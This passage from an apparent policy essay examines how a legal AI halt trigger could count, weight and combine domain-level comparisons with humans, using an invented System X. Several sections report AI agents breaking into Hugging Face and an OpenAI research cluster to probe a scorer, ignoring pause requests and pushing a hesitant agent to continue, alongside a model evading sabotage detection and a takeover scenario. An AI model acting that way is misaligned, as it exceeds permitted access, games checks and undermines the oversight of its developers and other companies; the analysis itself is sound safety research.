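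Suppose a system outperforms humans in domains that account for 60% of all wages, so it meets the trigger. Companies start using it, and total pay in those domains falls by half.

| | Wages before | Wages after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domains the system wins | 60 | 30 |
| Domains people win | 40 | 40 |
| System's share with current weights | 60% | 43% |
| System's share with base-year weights | 60% | 60% |

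With current weights, the system no longer meets the trigger, although it is as capable as before. More generally, let W be the share of wages in the domains it wins, and let r be the fraction of that pay that remains. The new share is

rW / (rW + 1 − W)

which is one half when r = (1 − W)/W. With W at 60%, a fall in pay of a third is enough. In the extreme case, a system that had replaced every worker except nurses would score zero, because nursing would be the only job that still paid wages.

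Fixed base-year weights solve this part of the problem. Some price indices work this way, tracking the cost of an unchanging basket of goods. The Remote Labor Index has a similar measure, autoflation, which is the percentage fall in the cost of its fixed set of projects when the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable worker, human or AI. Suppose people charge $500, $300 and $200 for three projects. If an AI system can do the $200 project for $20, the total cost falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18%. AI then does 20% of the work by value at the original prices, but only about 2% at the new ones.

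However, weights from a base year go out of date. Weights from 2024 omit jobs that appear in 2034, and people might move into those jobs because AI can't do them. Mazeika and colleagues expect this to matter less for AI than for earlier machines. A calculator couldn't do the next jobs of the people it replaced, but a system that could do all current remote work would probably have general abilities that apply to new work too.

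A legislature could add new occupations every few years while keeping the old ones at their base-year value, adjusted only for inflation. It should choose a base year before AI had much effect on pay. GDPval's wage data come from May 2024, which seems about as late as the base year should be.

### System X with wage weights

Suppose that the wages in System X's nine domains are divided as follows. The figures are invented, like its win rates.

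| Domain | Equal weight (%) | Wage weight (%) | Does System X win? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 11.1 | 2 | yes |
| Software and security | 11.1 | 9 | yes |
| Writing and translation | 11.1 | 7 | yes |
| Persuasion and sales | 11.1 | 13 | yes |
| Scientific research | 11.1 | 4 | yes |
| Law and finance | 11.1 | 13 | yes |
| Visual and spatial design | 11.1 | 9 | no |
| Managing and caring for people | 11.1 | 29 | no |
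| Running projects that last months | 11.1 | 14 | no |
| Total won | 67 | 48 | |

System X still wins six of the nine domains, but those six account for only 48% of wages. A trigger that weights domains by wages would not count that as "most", so it would not ban System X. Mathematics, software and research make up a third of the domains but only 15% of wages. Managing and caring for people, a single domain that System X loses, accounts for nearly twice that share.

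The margin is small. If law and finance accounted for 16% of a country's wages instead of 13%, and managing and caring for people accounted for 26% instead of 29%, System X would reach 51% and be banned there.

Wage weights also make the choices from earlier sections matter more. The memory and image tools didn't change the verdict under a plain count of the base list, but with wage weights either one alone would.

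| Version of System X | Equal weights (%) | Wage weights (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 67 | 48 |
| Spending limited to a professional's fee | 56 | 44 |
| With image tools | 78 | 57 |
| With a memory tool | 78 | 62 |
| With both tools | 89 | 71 |

Merging the three technical domains into one and splitting work with people into three lowered System X's plain count to 44%. Its wage-weighted result stays at 48%, because the technical domains still account for 15% of wages and work with people still accounts for 29%.

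## Weighting domains by the danger they carry

Wage weights put System X just below one half, mainly because it is worse than humans at managing and caring for people. But the purpose of a halt is to prevent harm, and a system that is bad at nursing can still attack a power network. A legislature worried about catastrophe could instead weight each domain by how much AI ability in it adds to the danger.

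Five kinds of ability would probably get most of the weight. Skill at cyber attacks and knowledge of biology could each help somebody kill many people. Persuasion would let a system recruit helpers or mislead the public, and long-range planning would let it keep an operation going for months. Skill at AI research would count because it could produce a system far more capable than the one the examiner tested. Translation and interior design would count for very little.

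Congress would have to write such weights into the Ban Act, whose published wording favours a plain count.

### Where the weights would come from

An examiner could start with threat models, which describe how a particular harm might come about. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, analyses each risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For a cyber attack, the examiner might ask whether the system can reach the internet, whether the attacker is a criminal or the system itself, and whether the system can find security flaws.

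Only the enabling capability corresponds to a domain, although the other two can greatly change the danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, although it is the more capable attacker. Under a weight based on ability alone, Astra would count as more dangerous, which is right if the concern is a criminal user but may be wrong if the concern is the model acting by itself.

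It is unclear how reassuring Astra's result is. In September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of failures in testing doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

The Shanghai report covers seven risk areas. Cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, and uncontrolled AI research fit reasonably well into System X's domains, but strategic deception, self-replication and collusion do not. No human profession involves copying oneself onto other computers, for example, so a list of domains based on human work has no entry that an examiner could weight for self-replication.

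The next step is a risk assessment, which puts numbers on the threat models. Let P_k be the probability that danger k leads to a catastrophe in a given year, and L_k the loss if it does. The expected loss is

H = Σ P_k L_k

The contribution of domain d is the amount by which H would fall if the system lost its ability there, and its weight is its share of all such contributions:

Δ_d = H − H(without d)

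ω_d = Δ_d / Σ Δ_d

The examiner can't estimate these probabilities from statistics, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened, and would have to rely on structured expert judgement. In this method, specialists separately estimate each probability and give a range. They also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows, and the analyst gives more weight in the average to those who do well. This weighting helps less with unprecedented events, because someone who can estimate last year's number of ransomware attacks may have no special insight into the chance of an engineered pandemic.

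Small disagreements can also multiply. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators of the July attack, describes how AI agents might take over an AI company and eventually seize power from governments. One reader summarised her scenario as seven steps, from a hidden group of agents inside the company to governments that depend on compromised systems. The whole sequence has a 48% chance if each step has a 90% chance of following the one before, but only a 0.8% chance if each has a 50% chance. Two experts with these estimates would differ by less than a factor of two on each step and by a factor of about 60 on the whole sequence.

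### Why a weighted sum can go wrong

Even perfectly accurate weights might not identify the dangerous systems, because some dangers need only one ability while others need several together, and a weighted sum treats both the same way.

Suppose there are only two dangers. A cyber attack needs just software skills and has an expected loss of 40. A biological attack needs both research and long-range planning and has an expected loss of 60. Removing software skills would reduce the total expected loss by 40, and removing either research or planning would reduce it by 60. These three reductions add up to 160, so the weights are 25% for software and 37.5% each for research and planning.

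| The system is good at | Weighted total (%) | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software only | 25 | 40 |
| Research only | 37.5 | 0 |
| Software and research | 62.5 | 40 |
| Research and planning | 75 | 60 |

A system good only at research gets a higher total than one good only at software, although the research system can't carry out either attack. With a cut-off of one half, the law would ban a system with software and research skills but allow one with software skills alone, though the two are equally dangerous.

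Dividing the loss from the biological attack equally between research and planning would give weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. That puts the first two systems in the right order, but research alone still earns 30% for no danger. In other cases no weights can work. Suppose a halt is necessary when a system combines software with planning, or research with persuasion, but not when it combines software with research, or planning with persuasion. Let a, b, c and e be the weights of software, planning, research and persuasion, and θ the cut-off. The law then needs

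a + b > θ and c + e > θ

a + c ≤ θ and b + e ≤ θ

Adding the two conditions in the first line gives a + b + c + e > 2θ, while adding the two in the second gives a + b + c + e ≤ 2θ. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and cut-off separates the dangerous combinations from the harmless ones.

A logical rule can. Let A_k be the set of abilities that danger k requires, s_d the system's level in ability d, and τ_kd the level that the danger requires. The system is dangerous if

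there is some danger k such that s_d ≥ τ_kd for every ability d in A_k

The word "some" means that one danger is enough, while "every" means that a system must meet all the requirements for that danger. For the biological attack, a system that could design a pathogen but couldn't organise its production would fall short. Separate capability limits that follow this logic could replace the phrase "most domains".

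OpenAI already uses such a rule in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it classifies dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can both devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Poor performance at law or nursing doesn't affect this classification.

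The levels τ_kd also differ from the human baselines in earlier sections because they depend on how well the target is protected. A system could beat the median security professional and still fail to break into a bank, or succeed while falling short of the best specialist.

### What the July attack showed

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of whether a system with obvious weaknesses can do serious damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's internal networks, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

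The agents' judgement was much worse than their hacking. Cotra reports that they had already found a general way to work out the answers to their assigned tasks, although the first accounts of the attack suggested that they were looking for those answers. According to Cotra, most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the automated scorer, which they believed would check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so days of intrusion into another company's systems did not improve their scores.

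Coordination was uneven too. Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm an outside company's infrastructure, and stopped. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI has not published a comparison of this model with people in law, management or sales, so nobody can say in how many domains it fell short. The harm was also limited, since OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Still, the attack shows that agents can break into a major technology company while making basic mistakes about why they are doing it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the independent investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to cover only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the later intrusion into the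 research cluster comes from OpenAI alone.

### Astra's rating and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

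The rating covers only cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra's biological and chemical capability one level lower, at High. That is still a strong rating, so the difference is evidence of an uneven profile but not of a large gap. Astra fell short more clearly on unfamiliar games, where it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, although the shortfall disappeared with the other harness.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives three reasons for the company's pause in training, none of them based on a count of domains: the Hugging Face incident, early signs that Astra might be Critical, and rapid progress in the company's internal research. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in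 place.

These reasons concern cyber attacks and the pace of AI research, two of the abilities that risk weights would emphasise. The pause shows that a company can act on a danger in one domain without deciding whether its model beats humans in general. It is weaker evidence about where a law should set its threshold, because OpenAI chose the standard and decided when it had met that standard.

### Whether weak spots make a system safer

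Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be a specialist that cannot carry out a plan across several domains unless people fill its gaps. Those people might notice what it was doing. The researchers therefore consider the risk of losing control of such a system arguably lower than with an evenly capable one, but they call for research to test this. They also observe that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill. If an attack requires reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge, a serious weakness in any of them could prevent it.

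A system's dependence on people protects against the system acting alone much more than against misuse, because the people who fill the gaps in its abilities may want the attack to succeed. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, thinks that teams of humans and AI may remain important for a long time because people can compensate for the system's weaknesses. She regards this as probably good news for methods that use some AI systems to monitor and constrain others. But criminals can compensate for those weaknesses too. If a system can write malicious software but is bad at choosing targets, its user can choose them.

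Agents can also make up for one another's weaknesses. According to OpenAI, in July some agents looked for security flaws, some searched for passwords and others handled communication. When individual runs ended, other agents could continue the work using notes on their message board, and Cotra describes projects that outlasted several agents. A system that is bad at long projects may therefore be more dangerous than it looks, at least when it can leave notes for its successors.

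A weakness can even make a system more dangerous. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for cases where a system has superhuman skill in a narrow area but little common sense. Such a system might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. This fairly describes the agents that attacked a company to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

The same paper warns that peaks in coding and research could speed up AI development. Machine learning researchers spend much of their time on engineering, so a model that excels at coding could speed up their work even if it is poor at thinking of new ideas. The faster research might then remove the model's other weaknesses. A halt triggered only once the system was good at most things would come after its coding ability had already sped up AI development.

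Toner is less sure that the weaknesses would disappear. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A business strategy may take years to succeed or fail, and much of what an employee knows about an organisation is hard to write down for a model. If she is right, systems may stay bad at management for a long time. Her explanation also implies that they will keep doing especially well at software, where exceptional ability is most worrying. She doesn't think lasting unevenness would make the transition to advanced AI calm. Who can cope with new abilities could depend on the order in which systems gain them, and she wants developers to push hard now on uses such as cyberdefence so that they keep up with the threats.

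Another warning sign is a rising floor, the minimum level a system reaches across every domain on the list. Morris and colleagues expect a higher floor to make new dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised abilities develop more easily from a stronger general base. They also think a system with a very low floor is unlikely to affect society much, since even a brilliant mathematician needs some memory and planning to accomplish anything. This supports the view that weak spots limit the danger a system poses, but only while they are very weak.

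Cotra considers the July attack more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She wrote in August that, within six months, agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. A reader objected that most routes to a takeover, such as a sudden coup by robots, would not be available that soon. The two positions are compatible because Cotra's forecast covers only the hidden operation, which is the first step toward a takeover.

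An AI's weaknesses seem to protect people best when a danger requires the missing ability and nobody can supply it. In a separate essay on the term AGI, Toner describes a self-sufficient AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else, and could therefore dispense with them. Such a system would need a very wide range of abilities, so a weakness in any one might delay it for years. Another of her milestones, fully automated AI research, requires far fewer abilities, and a single successful cyber attack may require fewer still.

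### System X with risk weights

Suppose that a panel of experts agrees on the following weights for System X's nine domains. Like the wage weights, they are invented.

| Domain | Risk weight (%) | Does System X win? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 5 | yes |
| Software and security | 30 | yes |
| Writing and translation | 2 | yes |
| Persuasion and sales | 15 | yes |
| Scientific research | 25 | yes |
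| Law and finance | 3 | yes |
| Visual and spatial design | 2 | no |
| Managing and caring for people | 3 | no |
| Running projects that last months | 15 | no |
| Total won | 80 | |

System X wins 80% of the total, compared with 67% under equal weights and 48% under wage weights. Managing and caring for people now makes up only 3%.

The weights would have to be very far off to change this verdict. If long projects got a higher weight and the other domains kept their proportions, System X would stay above one half until long projects made up about 47% of the total. A narrower system's result would be more sensitive to the weights. A system that beat humans only in software and security and in persuasion and sales would have 45%, but it would have 53% if the panel raised the weight of software and security from 30% to 40% and reduced the others in proportion.

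Lowering the cut-off would not make the sum work like an "any of these" rule. For persuasion alone to trigger a halt, the cut-off would have to be 15%. But mathematics, writing, law, design and managing people also add up to 15%, so a harmless system that was good at those five would trigger a halt too.

The risk-weighted total does not show when a system becomes able to cause a new kind of catastrophe. The memory tool adds long projects to System X's wins, which raises its total from 80% to 95%. Suppose that a cyber attack needs only software and security, that a biological attack needs both scientific research and long projects, and that beating the median professional in the required domains is enough for either attack. System X could then carry out a cyber attack without the tool, but a biological attack only with it.

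A stricter human baseline could also hide the first danger. Compared with the best specialist in each domain, System X is better only in mathematics and in software and security, which together have 35% of the weight. A trigger set at 50% would allow the system, even though it is better than any living human at finding security flaws.

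## Combining domain results into one verdict

The weighted totals for System X record whether it beats the human in each domain, but not by how much. Its 95% in mathematics and 65% in law and finance both count as wins, and its 40% in design and 20% in long projects both count as losses. An examiner can instead choose a combining rule that accounts for the size of each win and loss.

### Five rules

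The base case counts the domains won, which gives System X six out of nine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of generality for AI agents also has a level based on a majority. As the 2026 survey *Defining AI Agents* describes it, an agent reaches the fourth of five levels if it can operate successfully across the majority of human cognitive task domains, and the fifth only if it can do all human cognitive tasks. An agent can therefore reach the fourth level however badly it does in the remaining domains.

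With an odd number of domains, a system wins most of them exactly when its median win rate is above 50. System X's median is 70, its win rate in scientific research. A change in any one result can change the verdict only if that result crosses 50.

The arithmetic mean of the nine win rates is 62.8. If an examiner picked a domain at random and ran one comparison in it, System X would have a 62.8% chance of winning. The mean is a compensatory rule, since strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. It can therefore give a different verdict from the count of domains won. A system with win rates of 51 in five domains and zero in four wins most domains, but its mean is about 28. A system with win rates of 100 in four domains and 49 in five loses most domains, but its mean is about 72.

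The geometric mean multiplies the nine win rates and takes the ninth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean divides nine by the sum of the reciprocals (1/95 + 1/90 and so on), which gives low results even more influence. The minimum uses only the win rate from the worst domain.

| Rule | System X's result | Above 50? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of domains won | 6 of 9 (67%) | yes |
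| Arithmetic mean | 62.8 | yes |
| Geometric mean | 56.2 | yes |
| Harmonic mean | 48.5 | no |
| Minimum | 20 | no |

The Ban Act's phrase "most domains" best fits the method of counting domains. But if a law required a system to be better than humans "overall", a court could defend using any of the five methods.

### How much a strength can offset a weakness

All of these rules except the count belong to one family, the generalised mean. If s_d is the result in domain d and n is the number of domains, then

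M_p = [ (1/n) Σ s_d^p ]^(1/p)

The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches zero. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the minimum. System X's result drops below 50 at about p = −0.8.

The exponent p sets how far strengths may offset weaknesses. For a small improvement, one point in long projects, where System X has 20, is worth

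(95/20)^(1 − p)

times as much as one point in mathematics, where it has 95. Under the arithmetic mean the two points are worth the same. Under the geometric mean the point in long projects is worth almost five times as much, and under the harmonic mean about 23 times as much. Perfect results in mathematics, software and writing would raise System X's harmonic mean only to 49.6, still short of 50. Raising long projects from 20 to 22.5 would be enough on its own.

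The geometric mean is a compromise between these extremes. *An Information-Geometric Justification for Composite Coherence in Event-Based Narrative Extraction* (2026), which combines only two scores, prefers it because one very low score can make the result low even when the other is high, yet it still usefully distinguishes between balanced pairs.

People who design country rankings face the same choice. *Beyond headcount and human capital* (2026) cites an argument by Munda and Nardo that adding up scores assumes a high score can fully make up for a low one, and that a ranking shouldn't assume this where it isn't true. According to the paper, limits on offsetting are justified when strength elsewhere shouldn't make up for a deficit in something essential. An examiner therefore has to decide which of System X's domains are essential for which purposes. Long-range planning, for example, is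 essential for running a company but not for translating a contract.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5

The best-known use of the arithmetic mean on such a list is Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-domain test of GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5.

| Domain | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
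| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 |

These scores are out of date, but the Hendrycks and colleagues website lists no later model, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original figures. A newer score would be useful because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has suggested that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about the time of GPT-6 Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

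Hendrycks and colleagues don't believe that a strong domain makes up for a weak one. They compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its horsepower, as reported in ZDNet Korea's *GPT-5는 기억상실증 걸린 천재… MIT·스탠퍼드의 AGI진단, 근거는?*. Their average does let strong domains offset weak ones, but their definition of AGI doesn't, because it requires a score of 100%. No domain can score above 100%, so a system can average 100% only by getting full marks in every domain, and all the generalised means then agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likewise takes the definition to require parity with humans across the whole profile.

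With any lower bar, strong results in some domains can again offset weak results in others. A system could score 95 with full marks in nine domains and only 50% in the tenth. In the essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-domain paper, gives a 50% chance that a system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

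### A score that depends on a millionth

Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, objects to the arithmetic mean because it can hide a complete failure. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, he recalculates both models' totals with different exponents. He also proposes a measure that averages M_p over all exponents from −1 to 1:

½ ∫ M_p dp

| Rule | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
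| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's averaged measure | 7 | 24 |

His 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. The 16% is stranger, because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage and the geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny constant, ε. With the published domain scores, the calculation is

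100 × (0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × ε × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10)

and the answer depends heavily on ε.

| Value used instead of zero, as a share of full marks | GPT-5's geometric mean (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 49 |
| 1% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 31 |
| 0.01% | 24 |
| One millionth | 15 |
| Zero | 0 |

Fourati's 16% requires a constant of about one millionth. He suggests treating the constant as the smallest competence a test can detect, but detecting a success rate of one in a million would take about a million questions. A constant of 1% is more realistic for most tests, and it more than doubles GPT-5's result. It would also raise his averaged measure from 24% to about 36%.

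The same problem exaggerates progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%. More than half of the rise in the geometric mean would come from raising the memory score from 0% to 1%.

Fourati supports the averaged measure by comparing it with results on other tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on a different reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities, and because with a 1% floor GPT-5's score would be about halfway between its arithmetic mean and the better puzzle result.

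Still, the objection to the arithmetic mean doesn't depend on ε. Fourati also lists four models' scores on 17 benchmarks, and none of the scores is zero. GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower geometric mean (39.7 against 42.3). Much of the reversal comes from one test of understanding computer screens, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. Which model is better overall depends on how much weight one very low score should get.

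The choice of how to combine scores also arises within each domain, because each domain score is itself an average. GPT-5 got 70% for reasoning despite scoring zero on adaptation, a test of working out an unstated rule from feedback. A geometric mean with the same weights, again using a millionth in place of the zero, would reduce the 70% to 19%.

Fourati describes his measure as conservative, which is true for someone who wants to avoid announcing AGI too early. But when a fixed threshold triggers a halt, a lower exponent is less cautious. It can never raise the combined score, so the halt comes later or at the same time.

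### Reporting the floor and the peaks separately

An examiner could also report strengths and weaknesses separately instead of combining them into one number. Morris and colleagues would set a system's level of generality by its floor and track its spikes separately. They warn that a sudden spike could surprise people who tracked only the floor. A system with a floor at their Competent level, the median of skilled adults, might replace workers in particular sectors if it also had the right spikes, long before its floor reached the Expert level.

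The 2023 scale of AGI levels is more lenient, since a system needs to reach a level on only *most* tasks. System X beats the median professional in most domains, so it is roughly Competent on that scale. It would not be Competent if judged by its floor, the lowest result in any domain, because it wins only 20% of comparisons in long projects. Adding both the memory and image tools would raise the floor only to 30%, its result in managing and caring for people.

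Burnell and colleagues also prefer a profile of scores to a single total. They would say that a system below the human median in any of their ten faculties has significant weaknesses, and they expect it to struggle in at least some practical situations. They still have to combine several tasks into one result for each faculty. They suggest either simply aggregating the scores or using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability while allowing for differences between questions.

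There is good evidence that overall scores hide differences between current models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models on several aspects of teamwork and found that models with similar overall scores could score very differently on individual aspects. Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that an average can erase distinctions needed for a later conclusion. A regulator who knew only that a system averaged 62.8 couldn't tell whether it was excellent at finding security flaws or at writing poetry.

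Morris and colleagues' approach produces a profile of abilities rather than a single verdict, so a legislature using it as a legal trigger would need one limit for a system's weakest abilities and others for its strongest. A limit on the weakest alone would exempt a system that outperformed every human in every domain except nursing.

### When the weakest part limits the whole

Economists have their own reason for using a low exponent. Many tasks are complements, meaning that doing one of them better is worth more when the others also go well. A restaurant gains little from a brilliant chef if nobody washes the plates. The usual way to describe this is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

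Y = [ Σ α_i x_i^p ]^(1/p), where σ = 1/(1 − p)

Y is output, x_i is the amount of task i done, and α_i is the weight of that task. This is a weighted generalised mean. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

| Exponent p | Elasticity σ | Corresponding average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | infinite | arithmetic mean |
| 0 | 1 | geometric mean |
| −1 | 0.5 | harmonic mean |
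| towards minus infinity | towards 0 | minimum |

When σ is below 1, scarce tasks limit output however plentiful the others become. Suppose a company has nine equally important tasks, σ is 0.5, and AI makes it infinitely productive at eight of them. Its output would rise only ninefold, because the ninth task hasn't improved.

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti use an elasticity below 1 in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a model of economic growth. They find that automation increases growth only gradually, because the tasks people still do limit output even after machines have taken over most tasks. If they are right, a system with uneven abilities will change the economy more slowly than its best results suggest.

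But this doesn't justify applying a weakest-link rule to System X's own win rates. In the economic model, people keep doing the tasks that machines do badly, so the weakest link is a human worker rather than a machine. Suppose a company uses System X for the six domains it wins and hires median professionals for the other three. Each professional would win about 50% of comparisons with another median professional.

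| Rule | System X alone | System X with three professionals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 62.8 | 69.4 |
| Geometric mean | 56.2 | 67.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Minimum | 20 | 50 |

The three means now differ by less than four points, down from 14. Tools can fill gaps in the same way, as the memory file did for long projects. A weakest-link rule is therefore a poor guide to what people could do with a system, including people who want to misuse it.

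Win rates are also the wrong units for the production function, where x_i is an amount of work and half as much work means half as many clean plates. A 20% win rate doesn't mean that System X produces a fifth of what a professional does. Its plans might be nearly as good and narrowly lose most comparisons, or they might be worthless four times out of five.

The weakest-link argument is strongest for a system that has to work without people. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems are more likely to complement human workers, while more even ones may have little effect on jobs until they become cheaper than people, and then replace them quickly. A legislature would have some reason to track a system's lowest domain result if it mainly feared such a sudden replacement, but not if it was worried about cyber attacks.

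### Changing the measuring scale

Some rules give different answers when the examiner expresses the same results in different units. A win rate of 95% equals odds of 19 to 1, and 20% equals odds of 1 to 4. An examiner could convert System X's nine win rates to odds, average the odds, and convert the average back to a win rate.

| Rule | Using win rates | Using odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of domains won | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
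| Arithmetic mean | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Geometric mean | 56.2 | 67.2 |
| Minimum | 20 | 20 |

(The harmonic mean also stays at 48.5 with odds, but it wouldn't with most other scales.) With a cut-off of two thirds, System X would fail on both means if the examiner used win rates and pass on both if the examiner used odds.

Combining results is harder when domains use unrelated scales, such as points in a mathematics competition and dollars of sales. An examiner would combine the AI's results into one total, combine the human's results by the same rule, and compare the two totals. The rule is safe under a change of scale if the change can never alter which total is higher.

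| Permitted change of scale | Rules that are safe |
| --- | --- |
| A different order-preserving change in each domain | count |
| The same order-preserving change in every domain | count, minimum |
| Multiplying each domain by its own positive number | count, geometric mean |
| Adding a different number in each domain | count, arithmetic mean |
| Multiplying every domain by the same positive number | all five |

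The geometric mean is attractive when people can't agree on units, because measuring sales in cents instead of dollars doesn't change who ranks higher. Under the arithmetic mean, that change would give sales a hundred times the influence. But the geometric mean needs scales with a true zero, because adding ten points to everyone's mathematics score could change the verdict.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which rates AI systems by a weighted geometric mean, makes the stronger claim that its index is unaffected by order-preserving changes to each axis, as long as its normalisation step absorbs them. If that step did undo every such change, an arithmetic mean would have the same property. The geometric mean itself protects only against multiplying an axis's scores by a constant.

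Counting is the safest of the five methods because it uses only who did better in each domain. This is a considerable advantage for a law, since a developer can't change the verdict by arguing about units. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

### What voting theory implies

If each domain is treated as a voter, election theory might also limit the choice of combining rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one overall ranking. He proved that if such a rule places A above B whenever every voter does, and its ordering of A and B never depends on how voters rank other candidates, then the rule is a dictatorship, in which one voter always decides the result.

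For AI, this is mainly a problem for leaderboards. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt treat models as candidates and tasks as voters. They found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the overall ranking. For example, adding a weak model to a leaderboard based on ranks could change the order of the models above it. Uneven systems make such differences between tasks more likely.

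A pass or fail test against a fixed human baseline avoids this problem because the system and the human are the only two candidates. Releasing another model doesn't change which of them wins in law or mathematics. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two candidates, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. So Arrow's theorem is not an objection to counting domains. It doesn't rule out the averages either, since they use the size of each result as well as the order, but they need comparable scales.

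May's theorem doesn't show that a halt trigger should use a simple majority. A legislature may want to treat the system and the human differently, since wrongly allowing a dangerous system could be much worse than wrongly banning a safe one. It may also have good reasons to weight some domains more heavily.

Arrow's problem arises again when the law must apply to a series of systems. Suppose System A and its successor, System B, compare with the professional in three domains as follows.

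| Domain | Best | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | System A | professional | System B |
| Law | System B | System A | professional |
| Management | professional | System B | System A |

System A beats the professional in software and law, so a rule that counts domains would ban it. System B beats System A in law and management but beats the professional only in law, so it stays legal. A developer could truthfully advertise System B as better than the banned system in most domains.

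This couldn't happen in quite the same way with any of the four means on a fixed common scale, because a system with a higher combined result than a banned one would also be over the bar. But the count may be right about System B, which is worse than the professional at software. If the legislature mainly feared cyber attacks, System A was the one to ban.

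## Setting the cut-off and allowing for measurement error

After counting the domains in which a system outperforms humans, we still have to decide how many are enough. "Most" is the easiest wording to turn into a number because it ordinarily means more than half. The 90% and 95% in this table are only plausible readings of the stricter phrases.

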